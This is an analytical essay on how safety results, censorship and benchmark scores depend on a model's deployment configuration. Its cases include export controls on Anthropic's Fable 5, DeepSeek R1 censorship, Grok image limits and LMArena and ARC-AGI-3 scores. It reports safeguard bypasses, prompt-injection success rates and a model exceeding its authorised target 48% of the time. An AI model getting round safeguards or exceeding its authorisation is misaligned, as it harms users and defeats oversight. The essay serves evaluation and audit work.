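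The letter formally required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rules do not count US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. Under the letter, a French engineer in California with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable 5, but a French colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

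Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also applied to sending the models out of the country. An American abroad may therefore have needed a licence too, although Anthropic's summary mentions only foreign nationals.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker one, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, foreigners barred from Fable 5 could still get most of the same help from other models. The administration maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights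 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The legal basis was disputed from the start. One rule Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown also notes that the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export, and that is how customers use Fable 5. Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But compiled programs can also be reverse-engineered, and the rules expressly exclude them from deemed exports. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. At a congressional hearing in July, the official in charge of export controls confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed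 the order and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Why nationality is harder to check than location

A network address gives a user's rough location, but an ordinary request doesn't reveal their citizenship. Blocking every connection from abroad would have been quick, but foreign nationals in the United States could still have used the models. If 5% of 10 million users in the United States were foreign persons (both numbers are invented), Anthropic would still have been serving 500,000 people covered by the order. It could have asked users to declare their nationality, but some would have lied, and a company can face civil penalties under US export law even for unintentional violations.

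Nationality is harder still to check for business customers. An employer may know which of its staff are foreign nationals, but the AI provider usually sees only a company account. That account may serve an internal tool that hundreds of people use with a single API key, or an agent that runs overnight and sends its results to offices in several countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's analysis, warns that access through such tools could count as a deemed export even if no foreign employee logs in to Claude. It advises companies to check their aliases, routing logic and fallback settings for any remaining path to the two models, and to record which substitute they used.

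The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The only way to be sure within one evening that no foreign national used the models was to cut off everyone, including Americans. Anthropic might have kept some customers online with a few weeks to check documents or collect guarantees from employers.

### How access returned, and what changed

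On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This was far easier to apply than the first letter, because Anthropic could match the list to its accounts without having to consider the nationality of each organisation's employees. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained switched off.

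The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), users worldwide could use Fable 5 again from 1 July through Anthropic's own apps and API, but customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait longer. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to its other partners, including those abroad. Foreign partners could therefore still lack access to Mythos 5 after the legal restriction had ended.

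Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. It is unclear which of these steps persuaded the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that neither side had answered its questions by publication.

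Fable 5 came back under the same name with different safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and these went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A programmer who had tested Fable 5 on 10 June and returned to it in July could find Opus 4.8 doing more of the work. Results from the launch, such as the share of programming attempts that hit a refusal, were for the earlier classifiers. Anthropic disclosed this variation by announcing the change and notifying users of each switch.

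The new classifier applied to users everywhere, so a developer in Japan got more fallbacks because of an agreement between an American company and the American government, even though Japanese law had not changed.

### DeepSeek's service and its downloadable weights

In Anthropic's case, the government's letter became public within days. Users of Chinese models usually have to infer from the answers which rules apply. DeepSeek's R1 is useful for studying this because it is available both as open weights and as a service hosted by DeepSeek.

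*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that server-side filters in the official app monitor both prompts and answers, and can interrupt or overwrite a reply about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or the status of Taiwan. Running the weights elsewhere removes those filters but keeps whatever the model learned in training. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of filters and training in this way with a closed model.

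In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara tested the hosted version through DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had removed and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. They got no answer for 12 topics (1.9%). Four of these requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned an empty reply. For another 72 topics (11.1%), R1's visible reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

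In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the censorship built into R1, the model that DeepSeek distributes for download. They wrote 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, and R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. It seldom refused openly. In a larger set of censored prompts, 97.3% of its replies skipped the reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has always been part of the country.

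| Model and access | Prompts | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, DeepSeek's API | 646 topics, in Chinese | No answer | 1.9% |
| R1, DeepSeek's API | The same 646 topics | An answer with none of the topic's keywords | 11.1% |
| R1, as distributed for download | 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored in English, translated into Chinese | Stock answer or refusal | 99.6% |
| R1, as distributed for download | The same prompts, translated into Farsi | Stock answer or refusal | 61.2% |
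| V3, Microsoft's cloud | The same prompts, in English | Stock answer or refusal | 13.4% |

The table shows a much higher censorship rate for the downloadable R1 than for the hosted one, probably because the two teams measured different things. A real difference in that direction would be odd, since DeepSeek can add filters to its own service but not to a copy on someone else's computer. Naseh and colleagues built their large collection from prompts that R1 had already censored, so a high rate was almost guaranteed. They also counted party-line answers as censorship. Under Qiu and colleagues' method, an answer about Taiwan that repeats the official position would pass because it contains the word "Taiwan", while an honest answer that happened to use synonyms could fail.

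Researchers would have to send both versions the same prompts in the same language, and score the answers the same way, to measure how much censorship the hosted service adds. The existing rates do show that moving R1 to a private server doesn't remove the censorship, which matters to a European company that downloads the weights to avoid it. Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) support this. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek's server filters can't explain the difference, because the weights ran locally in those tests.

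What looks like a regional difference can also come from the language of the request. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factual questions about Chinese politics in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English prompts but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese. Someone in Berlin who asks in Chinese can therefore get more restricted answers than someone in Shanghai who runs the same weights and asks in English. In the notation F(n; a, l, t, r), this difference comes from the request r rather than the place l.

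Filters on a host's servers can still add to this. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some sensitive prompts to Qwen3 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced an error code instead of an answer, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model. Users can see an error, but they may not notice when a fluent answer leaves out the sensitive part.

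### Grok's limits on images of real people

In January 2026, the social network X announced content rules for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had asked it to alter photographs of real women and children to show them in bikinis or underwear. X first restricted Grok's image editing to paying subscribers. According to TechSpot (2026), this stopped free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on the desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in the app.

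On 14 January, X announced two further rules, which some news reports merged into one. It said the Grok account no longer edited images of real people in revealing clothing for any user. It also said it would "geoblock" (block by location) the creation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a worldwide ban on altered images and a regional ban on generated ones. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) described the editing ban as regional too. Anyone relying on the Associated Press article would have misunderstood what Grok did in countries without such a law.

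The editing ban failed its first tests. Matthews (2026) reported in the *Washington Times* that staff at The Verge, a technology news site, could still undress people in photographs the next day and put Musk in a bikini. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, could still make photorealistic nudity on Grok.com. X's announcement covered the Grok account and Grok inside X but did not mention that separate website, so people in blocked countries might have been able to avoid the block by using it.

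These tests show little about the geoblock. The Verge tested editing, which X had said it blocked everywhere, and Bouchaud used an interface that the announcement did not cover. A proper test would send the same requests from accounts in one country that bans the images and one that doesn't, then repeat them through a VPN. It would also need a list of the countries where the geoblock applies. TechSpot names the United Kingdom, but X's rule depends on whether the images are illegal, so users elsewhere would have to know their country's law on synthetic images to predict what Grok would do.

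### National versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI has published rules for adapting ChatGPT to whole countries. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains that governments want AI that fits their languages, laws and culture, but that few countries can build a leading model themselves. The company was testing a version for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. It was also reportedly working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version for the United Arab Emirates that would reflect the local dialect, culture and law (eWeek, *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, 2026).

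OpenAI sets limits on such versions. No deployment may enable persecution or mass surveillance, or erode people's participation in civic life. In products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, localisation can change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It promises the same for information it adds.

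This is much more than DeepSeek's users get. With such a notice, a reader could tell that information was left out for legal reasons, not because the model lacked it, and look for it elsewhere. But the promise about notices covers OpenAI's own consumer products, so a student who uses another company's app built on the same model may not see one. Estonia is an easy first case because adding a school curriculum rarely requires hiding anything. A harder case would be a country that bans both criticism of its ruler and telling users that such criticism has been removed. OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its promise or leave the country, and its published approach does not specify which it would do.

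### Obeying local law and showing the rules

There is a good case for following local law even where it is stricter than the provider would like. A company in California has no obvious right to overrule another country's parliament on synthetic nudity or the protection of children. If it refuses to comply, it may have to withdraw, and people there would lose the whole service. Regional versions also limit each rule to the places where it is law. With a single global product, a provider that wanted to obey every government would have to apply all their prohibitions to everyone.

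Not all laws deserve this deference. Qiu and colleagues describe China's rules for generative AI as requiring conformity with state ideology, and a model that follows them can mislead people about their own history. A provider might reasonably decide to offer a restricted service because it still helps people with their work or studies, or decide not to because that would mean taking part in censorship. But it can't honestly make that decision for users who don't know the restriction exists.

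The reasons for obeying a local law usually don't justify hiding it from users. A notice in Grok that British law is the reason for a block takes nothing away from British users and lets them complain to the right institution. Notices about local rules have the same drawbacks as notices about classifiers and experiments, so a provider could show them only on answers that a local rule has changed and publish a dated list of the rules by country. If a government forbids these disclosures, the provider could still tell users elsewhere which countries are affected.

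### What a compliance statement for one country covers

A compliance statement combines a claim about the system with a claim about the law. Let L_A be the requirements of country A. To comply there, a provider needs

F(n; a, l_A, t, r) to satisfy L_A

for the accounts a and requests r that the law covers. For country B it needs F(n; a, l_B, t, r) to satisfy L_B. Both the configuration and the standard may have changed, although the name n has not.

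X could have truthfully told a British regulator that it blocked these images in Britain, even while Grok still produced them in a country with no such law. A Chinese model's compliance with Chinese content rules may be a reason for a Taiwanese newspaper not to use it. When the configuration is the same everywhere, as with Fable 5's new classifier in Anthropic's own apps, the results of a test of how well it blocks attacks would hold in other countries, but a lawyer's conclusion about American export rules still would not.

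CAISI's work on DeepSeek shows that a description of a test can easily omit where the model was run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) measured the model's capabilities by running the downloadable weights on rented cloud servers. This is a sensible way to compare models, and a company that hosts V4 Pro itself can use the results. They are weaker evidence about requests that pass through DeepSeek's own servers in another country, where the provider can add filters. The evaluation did not test for censorship, so it provides no evidence about it in either setting.

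A regional claim also depends on the provider's guess about where each user is. Suppose a block works for everyone the provider places in Britain, but the provider places 2% of the 10 million users there in another country. The block then fails for 200,000 people, and a test from an ordinary British home connection would find nothing wrong.

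## What a published safety result covers

Readers who apply a published safety result to everything sold under a model's name assume that the untested configurations behave like the tested one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is useful for examining that assumption because Anthropic is unusually explicit about which version it used for each test.

### What Anthropic tested for the Fable 5 card

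Anthropic generally used Mythos 5, which lacks the extra safeguards, to test what the model can do, and Fable 5, which has them, to test what the public gets. For much of the work on biological and chemical weapons, it instead tested an earlier "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

| Subject | What Anthropic tested |
|---|---|
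| Biological and chemical weapons: expert attacks, trials with human teams, automated tests on known weapons | An earlier helpful-only version |
| Novel biological weapons: automated tests | Final Mythos 5 |
| Skill at cyberattacks | Mythos 5 through the API, safeguards off |
| Strength of the cyber safeguards | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Harmful requests, self-harm, child safety | Mythos 5, and Fable 5 both with and without the system prompt of the Claude app |
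| Hidden instructions that hijack an agent | Mythos 5 |
| Alignment, meaning whether the model pursues goals it shouldn't | Mostly Mythos 5 and its earlier snapshots |

The claim that "Fable 5 passed Anthropic's safety tests" therefore relies largely on tests of other systems. Anthropic published no scores for Fable 5's skill at cyberattacks. In those tests, Fable 5's classifiers consistently fired and passed the work to Opus 4.8, so the company concluded that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. For alignment, Anthropic argued in its launch post that "Fable 5's level of alignment will be similar" to that of the version it tested, because both are the same underlying model.

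Both inferences are reasonable. The alignment claim should hold for as long as Anthropic serves the same snapshot, because a snapshot's weights stay fixed. But the claim about cyberattacks depends on a classifier that Anthropic can retrain at any time, and Anthropic retrained it within a month.

### When testing without safeguards is cautious

Safeguards that only block or weaken answers can't make a model more useful to a criminal. If u(c) is the most help that a malicious user can get from configuration c, then

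u(Fable 5) ≤ u(Mythos 5)

and a reassuring result for Mythos 5 would cover Fable 5 too. An alarming result shows what is at stake if the safeguards fail. Without them, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Ordinary Fable 5 customers don't get that ability, but someone who stole the weights would.

Testers use helpful-only versions for a related reason. A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. In one test, Anthropic told its models to run a campaign on a simulated social network to discourage people from voting. The finished models refused almost from the first message, while the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 met 67.1% of the criteria for a successful campaign.

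However, the result is an upper limit only if the tested version is at least as capable as the released one. Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, though it expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That is probably right, but the missing comparison matters because Anthropic found it much harder than with earlier models to judge whether Mythos 5 had crossed the company's threshold for novel biological weapons. The automated tests on the final model make this gap less serious.

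Testers also have to set the model up to perform as well as it can. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5's average rose from 10.44 to 10.75 of 16 possible steps when software prompted it to continue after it had stopped early. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested early versions of the model on simulated networks, noted that a larger token limit would probably have improved the results.

A test without safeguards is much less informative about behaviour that the safeguards cause. It can't show, for example, how often a classifier blocks a chemist's harmless request or whether the fallback model handles requests well.

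Prompt injection is a less obvious case, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or document, hoping an agent will obey it. Anthropic tested only Mythos 5 because Fable 5's classifiers would "conflate safeguards interventions with the model's own response." That is sensible for studying the model, and Anthropic then concluded that Fable 5 inherits Mythos 5's resistance. But after a fallback, Opus 4.8 generates the responses. In Anthropic's coding tests, attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched on. Extra safeguards reduced these rates to 0.41% and 2.09%. An agent that switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through a task may therefore become easier to hijack, and tests of Mythos 5 alone can't show how often that happens.

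For agents that use a web browser, the result depended almost entirely on the safeguards. Attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 without safeguards, 6.5% with those Anthropic had deployed at the time, and 0% with an updated set it planned to deploy. All three figures appear in the same table row, but the 0% did not yet apply to the product in early June.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a new test, and that Astra never did. OpenAI says it ran Sol "without production safeguards", so 48% isn't an estimate for customers who had those safeguards. The wording doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without them. If Astra had them, some of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

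### The claude.ai system prompt

Anthropic acknowledges in the summary of the Fable 5 card that the model had got worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room to improve on child safety. It adds that these issues were "largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt." That prompt comes with Anthropic's chat app but not with the API.

The problems appeared mainly in long conversations. To test how a model handles these, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A grader then checks whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The scores below are the share of conversations in which it did.

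| Test | Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Suicide and self-harm | Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| Child safety | Fable 5 | 88% | 96% |
| Child safety | Opus 4.8 | 89% | 96% |
| Child safety | Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 85% |

Fable 5 failed in 42% of the self-harm conversations without the prompt and in 4% with it. Anthropic gives margins of error of 14 and 6 percentage points, which suggests only about 50 conversations in each test if these are ordinary 95% intervals. The 38-point gap is still too large to be due to chance.

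The models' ranking also changes. On claude.ai, Fable 5 has the best self-harm score of the three, but through the API without a prompt it has the worst, although the error margins there overlap. A company that used the claude.ai figures to choose a model for a counselling service could pick the one that performs worst in its product.

Fable 5's system prompt on claude.ai directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, because the model may otherwise recommend one that has been discontinued. Another company's diet app that uses the model without this instruction could therefore send users to the discontinued helpline. The claude.ai prompt also made the model less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm, a practice clinicians dispute, or to give people diagnoses they hadn't mentioned. It had less effect on how often the model agreed that self-harm is an effective way to cope.

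Anthropic names claude.ai in the summary, prints both sets of scores, and encourages developers to add comparable instructions wherever users may be in distress. The summary becomes misleading when a salesperson or journalist shortens it to "the self-harm problems were fixed", which leaves out the mention of claude.ai.

Companies have good reason to fix such problems in the prompt first, because they can rewrite a prompt in days, while a change in training may have to wait for the next model. But a prompt fix protects only people who use a product with that prompt. The gap remains in later models. Anthropic reported that the claude.ai instructions also improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests compared with the API, and that they helped Fable 5.1 as well.

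Most API customers, such as a homework app or a pharmacy's assistant, use their own system prompt, so neither column of the table quite applies to them. Their prompt might make the model more careful or less. Copying the safety instructions from claude.ai is a reasonable start, but it doesn't guarantee safer behavior. Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child safety with the claude.ai prompt than without one, by more than its margins of error would easily explain. Customers need to test the model with their own prompt, and test again when either changes.

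### When one configuration fails more often

The self-harm scores show a large difference between two known configurations. Often the reader has a result for only one of them. Suppose a provider publishes a failure rate of 0.1%, measured on a configuration that serves 90% of its traffic. The other 10% of traffic goes to a configuration that fails 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

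which is nearly three times the published rate. People on the untested configuration face 20 times the published rate. In a million conversations, they would have 2,000 of the 2,900 failures, despite having only a tenth of the conversations.

If nobody has tested the smaller configuration, the published result only narrows the overall failure rate to between 0.09%, if that configuration never fails, and 10.09%, if it always does. In practice, a provider will know enough about the untested configuration to rule out most of that range, but a reader outside the company may not.

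Sampling from all traffic helps only if the tester separates the results by configuration. Of 3,000 requests chosen at random, about 300 would go to the smaller configuration, where about six would fail. The other 2,700 would produce about three failures. A tester who reported only the total would publish a failure rate of roughly 0.3% and miss the difference between configurations. To show that the smaller configuration meets the 0.1% standard, the tester would need about 3,000 results from it with no failures, because a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n attempts without a failure.

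The overall rate can also change even if no model, prompt or classifier does. If the provider moved more customers to the worse configuration, so that this configuration served 30% of traffic, the overall rate would rise to 0.67%, although both sets of test results would still be correct.

The useful figure depends on the reader. An insurer that covers every user of a product needs the overall rate and the traffic shares behind it. A hospital needs the rate for the configuration its own account gets, which could be much worse than the average.

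### A card that changes after release

The Fable 5 card has had several versions, though its title page is still dated 9 June 2026. On 11 June, Anthropic added the new description of the safeguard against frontier AI development and changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. For the two days before that, those figures had the wrong name for the configuration that produced the scores. Anthropic also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

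On 25 June the developer changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. It also corrected its account of another benchmark, which described a grading change it hadn't yet made when it ran the tests.

These are ordinary corrections, and the changelog makes them easy to find. But two people who quote "the Fable 5 system card" may disagree because they read different versions, so a citation needs the version's date as well as the title.

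The Fable 5 system changed faster than its system card. Anthropic warns that it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from model releases, and it calls its Fable 5 results on harmful requests a "point-in-time snapshot" from early June. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier. The self-harm results probably still applied, since they depend mainly on the weights and the system prompt, but the tests of attacks on the cyber safeguards needed repeating.

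Test results can also go out of date because the safeguards have improved. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, developed a way around an earlier version of the safeguards and then needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Someone who had read only about the first bypass would have underestimated the launch version's protection.

### The Llama 4 entry on LMArena

Benchmark scores raise the same problem in a simpler form. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta advertised that "an experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one.

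The downloadable Maverick was a different model from the one entered on LMArena. According to The Verge's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Meta acknowledged in fine print that it had optimised the LMArena entry "for conversationality". LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the entry tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

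In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model. The heise article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry had "Experimental" in its name. Despite its headline, the article describes something closer to poor disclosure than to forgery. The rating was genuine, but a developer who downloaded Maverick because of it got a different model from the one rated.

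LMArena promised to update its policy, and did so in stages. The policy that LMArena (2025) published in May limited the public leaderboard to publicly available models, but did not require a provider to confirm that it had released the same model it submitted before release. In September the site began marking scores from pre-release voting as "preliminary" until enough people had voted after the release, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). By April 2026 the site, now called Arena, required providers that wanted an early listing to confirm in writing that the two models were identical. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the site will remove a model if the two differ.

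That rule would have caught a case like Maverick, but it still allows some differences. The April 2026 policy let a provider choose the system prompt for a public model's entry, so the same weights could have behaved differently in the provider's own app. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes the sentence allowing that choice. The written confirmation also covers only the model at release, and an alias can later point to a different model.

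A published rating can also be too high because the company tested many versions and chose the best. Cohere, summarising *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of LMArena, reports that Meta had as many as 27 models in private testing in a single month. If 27 equally good models each got a rating with a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, and a company that released that model could advertise the inflated rating. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* counters that any provider may test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that the policy had been public since March 2024. This answers the charge of favouritism better than the statistical problem. The site's later requirement for fresh votes addresses the statistical problem more directly, because the random errors in the earlier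 votes don't carry over to the new ones.

LMArena used a neater solution in its image model listings, where it gave separate names to versions of ByteDance's Seedream 4 because they were hosted on another company's platform.

### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

The same weights can also produce different scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal. To play them, the model needs a harness, the software that passes it information, gives it tools and controls what it remembers.

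OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, but only with a special setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize's report on the previous model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains the two setups. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of $19,000.

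OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had changed only the same two settings, memory of past reasoning and condensing. Its complaint is reasonable, since a person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also do badly.

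ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, though. It gives every model the same minimal interface, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, so scores are easier to compare between companies. The model in the adapted setup is the one customers get, unlike Meta's experimental Maverick, and developers can switch on similar settings. The 100% is therefore a fair description of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with those settings, but a company whose software discards the model's reasoning after each request should expect something closer to 70.3%. OpenAI advertised the earlier 99.9% under the model's name without mentioning the harness in the same sentence.

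A safety test can underestimate the most a model can do, even if the result looks cautious because the safeguards were off. If the test harness lowered the model's score on a dangerous skill by 30 points, a criminal with better software could exceed the reported result.

### Repeating a test on Fable 5

Outside evaluators who tested Fable 5 had to decide whether an answer from its fallback model should count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis included the fallback model's answers, which it gave on roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's main index. The article says another evaluator, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

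Counting fallback answers hardly changed Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14% with them and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with fallback answers counted, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th without them. The difference of about 38 points comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5's safeguards were triggered. By this calculation, Opus 4.8 wrote about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score.

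The higher score reflects the help a student would get in the Claude app, and the lower score reflects what a laboratory would get if its software used the API's default settings. Neither score is a clean measurement of Fable 5's knowledge of science.

Evaluators could make these calculations because the fallbacks were visible, though some were easy to miss. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, some tasks switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer. The evaluators separated the results and found a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that used only Fable 5 and 17.6% for tasks that also used Opus 4.8.

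Anthropic at first used a hidden safeguard against frontier AI development, which would have made it impossible for evaluators to tell Fable 5's failures from the safeguard's effects. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how people evaluate AI, raised this objection to hidden safeguards.

A little algebra shows why more testing would not have solved the problem. Let f be the model's normal failure rate, g its failure rate when weakened, and s the share of test questions that trigger the safeguard. The evaluator observes only

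(1 − s) · f + s · g

Suppose the measured failure rate is 30%. The model may fail 30% of the time without any interference from a safeguard. Or it may normally fail 20% of the time but 80% when the safeguard weakens it, which happens on one question in six. Testing more questions would make the 30% more precise but would not show which explanation is right. If the fallback is visible, the evaluator can count the affected questions and score them separately from the rest.

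The objection is much stronger for some tests than for others. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect only a tiny share of traffic, so a test of history or contract law would almost certainly have been unaffected. A test of whether Fable 5 can improve the training of language models would have involved exactly the kind of work the safeguard targeted, and outsiders need such tests to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development.

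### What customers, researchers and auditors need to know

A customer who wants to rely on a published safety result has to check that the test setup matches its own product. For a counselling app built on Fable 5, the customer needs to know which system prompt Anthropic used in the self-harm test and whether a flagged message gets a refusal or an answer from another model. The customer can't tell either from the model's name in the contract. If the published test used a different setup, the result can still be a reason to shortlist the model, but the customer needs to run its own test before launch.

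If a second team repeats a study of "Fable 5" and gets a different result, the first team may have made a mistake, or the classifier, system prompt, harness or effort level may have changed. Researchers can look for the cause if they record these details, along with the date, the surface and the model named in each response. These records don't restore the old configuration, so some studies of hosted models can't be repeated exactly even when both teams work carefully.

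The terms of access can also prevent an independent check. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days so it could detect misuse. This would have exposed the private questions that the tests depend on.

An auditor has to be especially careful with evidence from a substitute model. The roughly 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public bug bounty targeted Opus 4.8, while the private competition on Fable 5 received only about 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. An auditor who combined the two and wrote that Fable 5 had survived about 102,000 attempts would overstate the number of attempts on it roughly fiftyfold.

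A company's published promises about how its model should behave need the same scrutiny, because they usually describe only the model, while users deal with the model plus everything around it. Forethought suggests that companies publish a "system spec" covering the whole deployment, or declare that their existing standards apply to any setup as well as to the model itself. An auditor could then treat a harmful system prompt or an undisclosed change to the answers as a breach, even if the underlying model had passed every test.

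## Testing from outside which model is being served

A customer who knows which configuration a safety result covers still has to find out whether the service they pay for runs that configuration. They can usually collect only the text it returns. Because answers vary at random even when the configuration stays the same, they have to compare many answers from the service with many from a reference they trust.

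Let P be the distribution of the reference's answers and Q that of the service's. The test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test

and measures how badly the collected answers fit it. The false positive rate is how often the test rejects this assumption when it is true, and the tester chooses that rate in advance, usually 5% or 1%. The power is how often the test rejects the assumption when the distributions really differ. A test with low power passes almost everything, so a pass means little unless the tester knows the power.

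For an open-weight model, the reference is easy to get. The tester downloads the published weights and runs them on a computer they control.

### Model Equality Testing, step by step

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test that needs only text from the reference model and the service. They began with 25 prompts, each a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. They drew 250 answers from each, an average of 10 per prompt.

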